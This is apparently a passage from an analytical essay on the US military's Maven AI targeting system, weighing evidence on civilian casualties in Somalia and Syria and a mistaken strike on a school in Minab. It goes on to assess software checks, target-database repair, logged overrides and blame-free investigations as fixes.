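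The change in the share of harmful strikes could also be chance. Suppose the fractions stand for 9 strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. If the true risk had stayed the same, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur more than a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that they would not harm civilians. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces had been able to target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab only if they threatened the United States, but could now target anyone they judged to be a member. The looser rules covered only about the last nine months of the earlier period and apparently all of the later one. The change in rules would be expected to increase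 both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without Maven.

The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so the later period includes both assisted and unassisted strikes. The casualty data are also contested. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, while Airwars put the number of deaths up to 6,800% higher. Airwars's minimum counts are probably closer to the truth because they include reports from local communities, but they would also rise if more people started reporting.

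The study therefore can't show that Maven killed civilians, and *The Intercept* acknowledges that other factors contributed. It calls establishing AI's role across a large enough sample of cases "nigh impossible". Its main conclusion, that the data give no evidence that Maven reduced harm, is more modest and better supported. The data don't rule out a reduction, because the toll under the looser rules might have been even higher without Maven.

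A better comparison would be between strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Commanders might have used Maven for the harder cases, so a researcher would also have to match the strikes by type of target and location. The Pentagon already has the records needed for this comparison.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case that shows what investigators could learn from such records. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven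 correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as a threat.

### Adding more AI checks

Central Command responded to Minab partly by having software do more of the checking. The Yeshiva World reports that the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command also added more public information to the process.

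There is a reasonable case for using software to check target lists for sites that have become civilian. An internet search could have found the school, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Software can run such searches for every site on a list, which people cannot. Suppose 30 of 3,000 targets have become civilian. A check that catches 27 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 2,970 targets produces 324 flags. If each review takes half an hour, reviewers could examine the flagged targets in 162 hours, compared with 1,500 hours for the whole list.

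The other three civilian sites would still be on the list, and reviewers might now trust them more because the software had not flagged them. Staff had apparently already made this mistake when they expected Maven to find stale data. An enemy could also fake a school's online presence to protect a missile store, so reviewers need a way to resolve flags as well as raise them.

No results from the new checks are public. A search would have found one school, but people concluded this after they knew where to look, so it is weak evidence of how many sites a search would miss or wrongly flag. Central Command could measure this by planting disguised schools and clinics in an exercise target list. It would have to count how many the software flagged and how many the staff removed, and compare how carefully people examined unflagged targets with and without the new checks.

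### Repairing the record

Maven cannot correct the authoritative target database, according to The Yeshiva World. If Maven flags a building as a school, someone still has to change the entry, or the next headquarters to use the database will receive the old label. The analyst's note in 2019 was lost in the same gap between flagging a problem and correcting the database.

Linking the separate tools to the database and finishing the overdue replacement for MIDB would address that failure directly. The evidence for this is one well-described case, supported by Belgrade and the auditors' 2020 findings. It doesn't show how many other notes exist only in the unconnected tools, but a search of those tools could establish that quite quickly. A link would not have been enough by itself if commanders really did bypass warnings about old data.

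### Making checks harder to skip

If commanders can dismiss a warning to save time, the software could instead withhold coordinates until someone has examined a recent image. An officer could override the block in an emergency, but only by giving a name and a reason. CNN's account of the bypassed warnings supports this approach, though no published trial shows that it works with a military staff. People might get around it by clicking "reviewed" without looking, and staff had reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. The log therefore needs to show which image the reviewer opened and when it was taken.

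Making vetting compulsory would have a similar effect if there are enough people to do it. Central Command says it has strengthened its procedures for refreshing targets before a strike, and during the war it brought in more analysts. Neither the number of analysts nor the rate at which they reject targets is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the new reviews are finding mistakes.

### Learning before the blame is settled

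Central Command's restrictions on the Minab interviews kept useful information from officers who were still choosing targets. US military aviation has a way to avoid this problem. After a crash, one team looks for the causes so that other crews can avoid them. This team can promise witnesses that the military won't use their statements to punish them. A separate investigation gathers evidence for legal and disciplinary action. Aviation has become much safer for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much this arrangement helped.

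A targeting mistake that kills civilians is harder to investigate than most crashes because the victims' families and foreign governments have a strong claim to see the evidence, so confidential interviews can't replace a public account. But within days, Central Command could have sent every headquarters that uses the system a warning such as "do not rely on Maven to detect old entries" without revealing anything about who was at fault.
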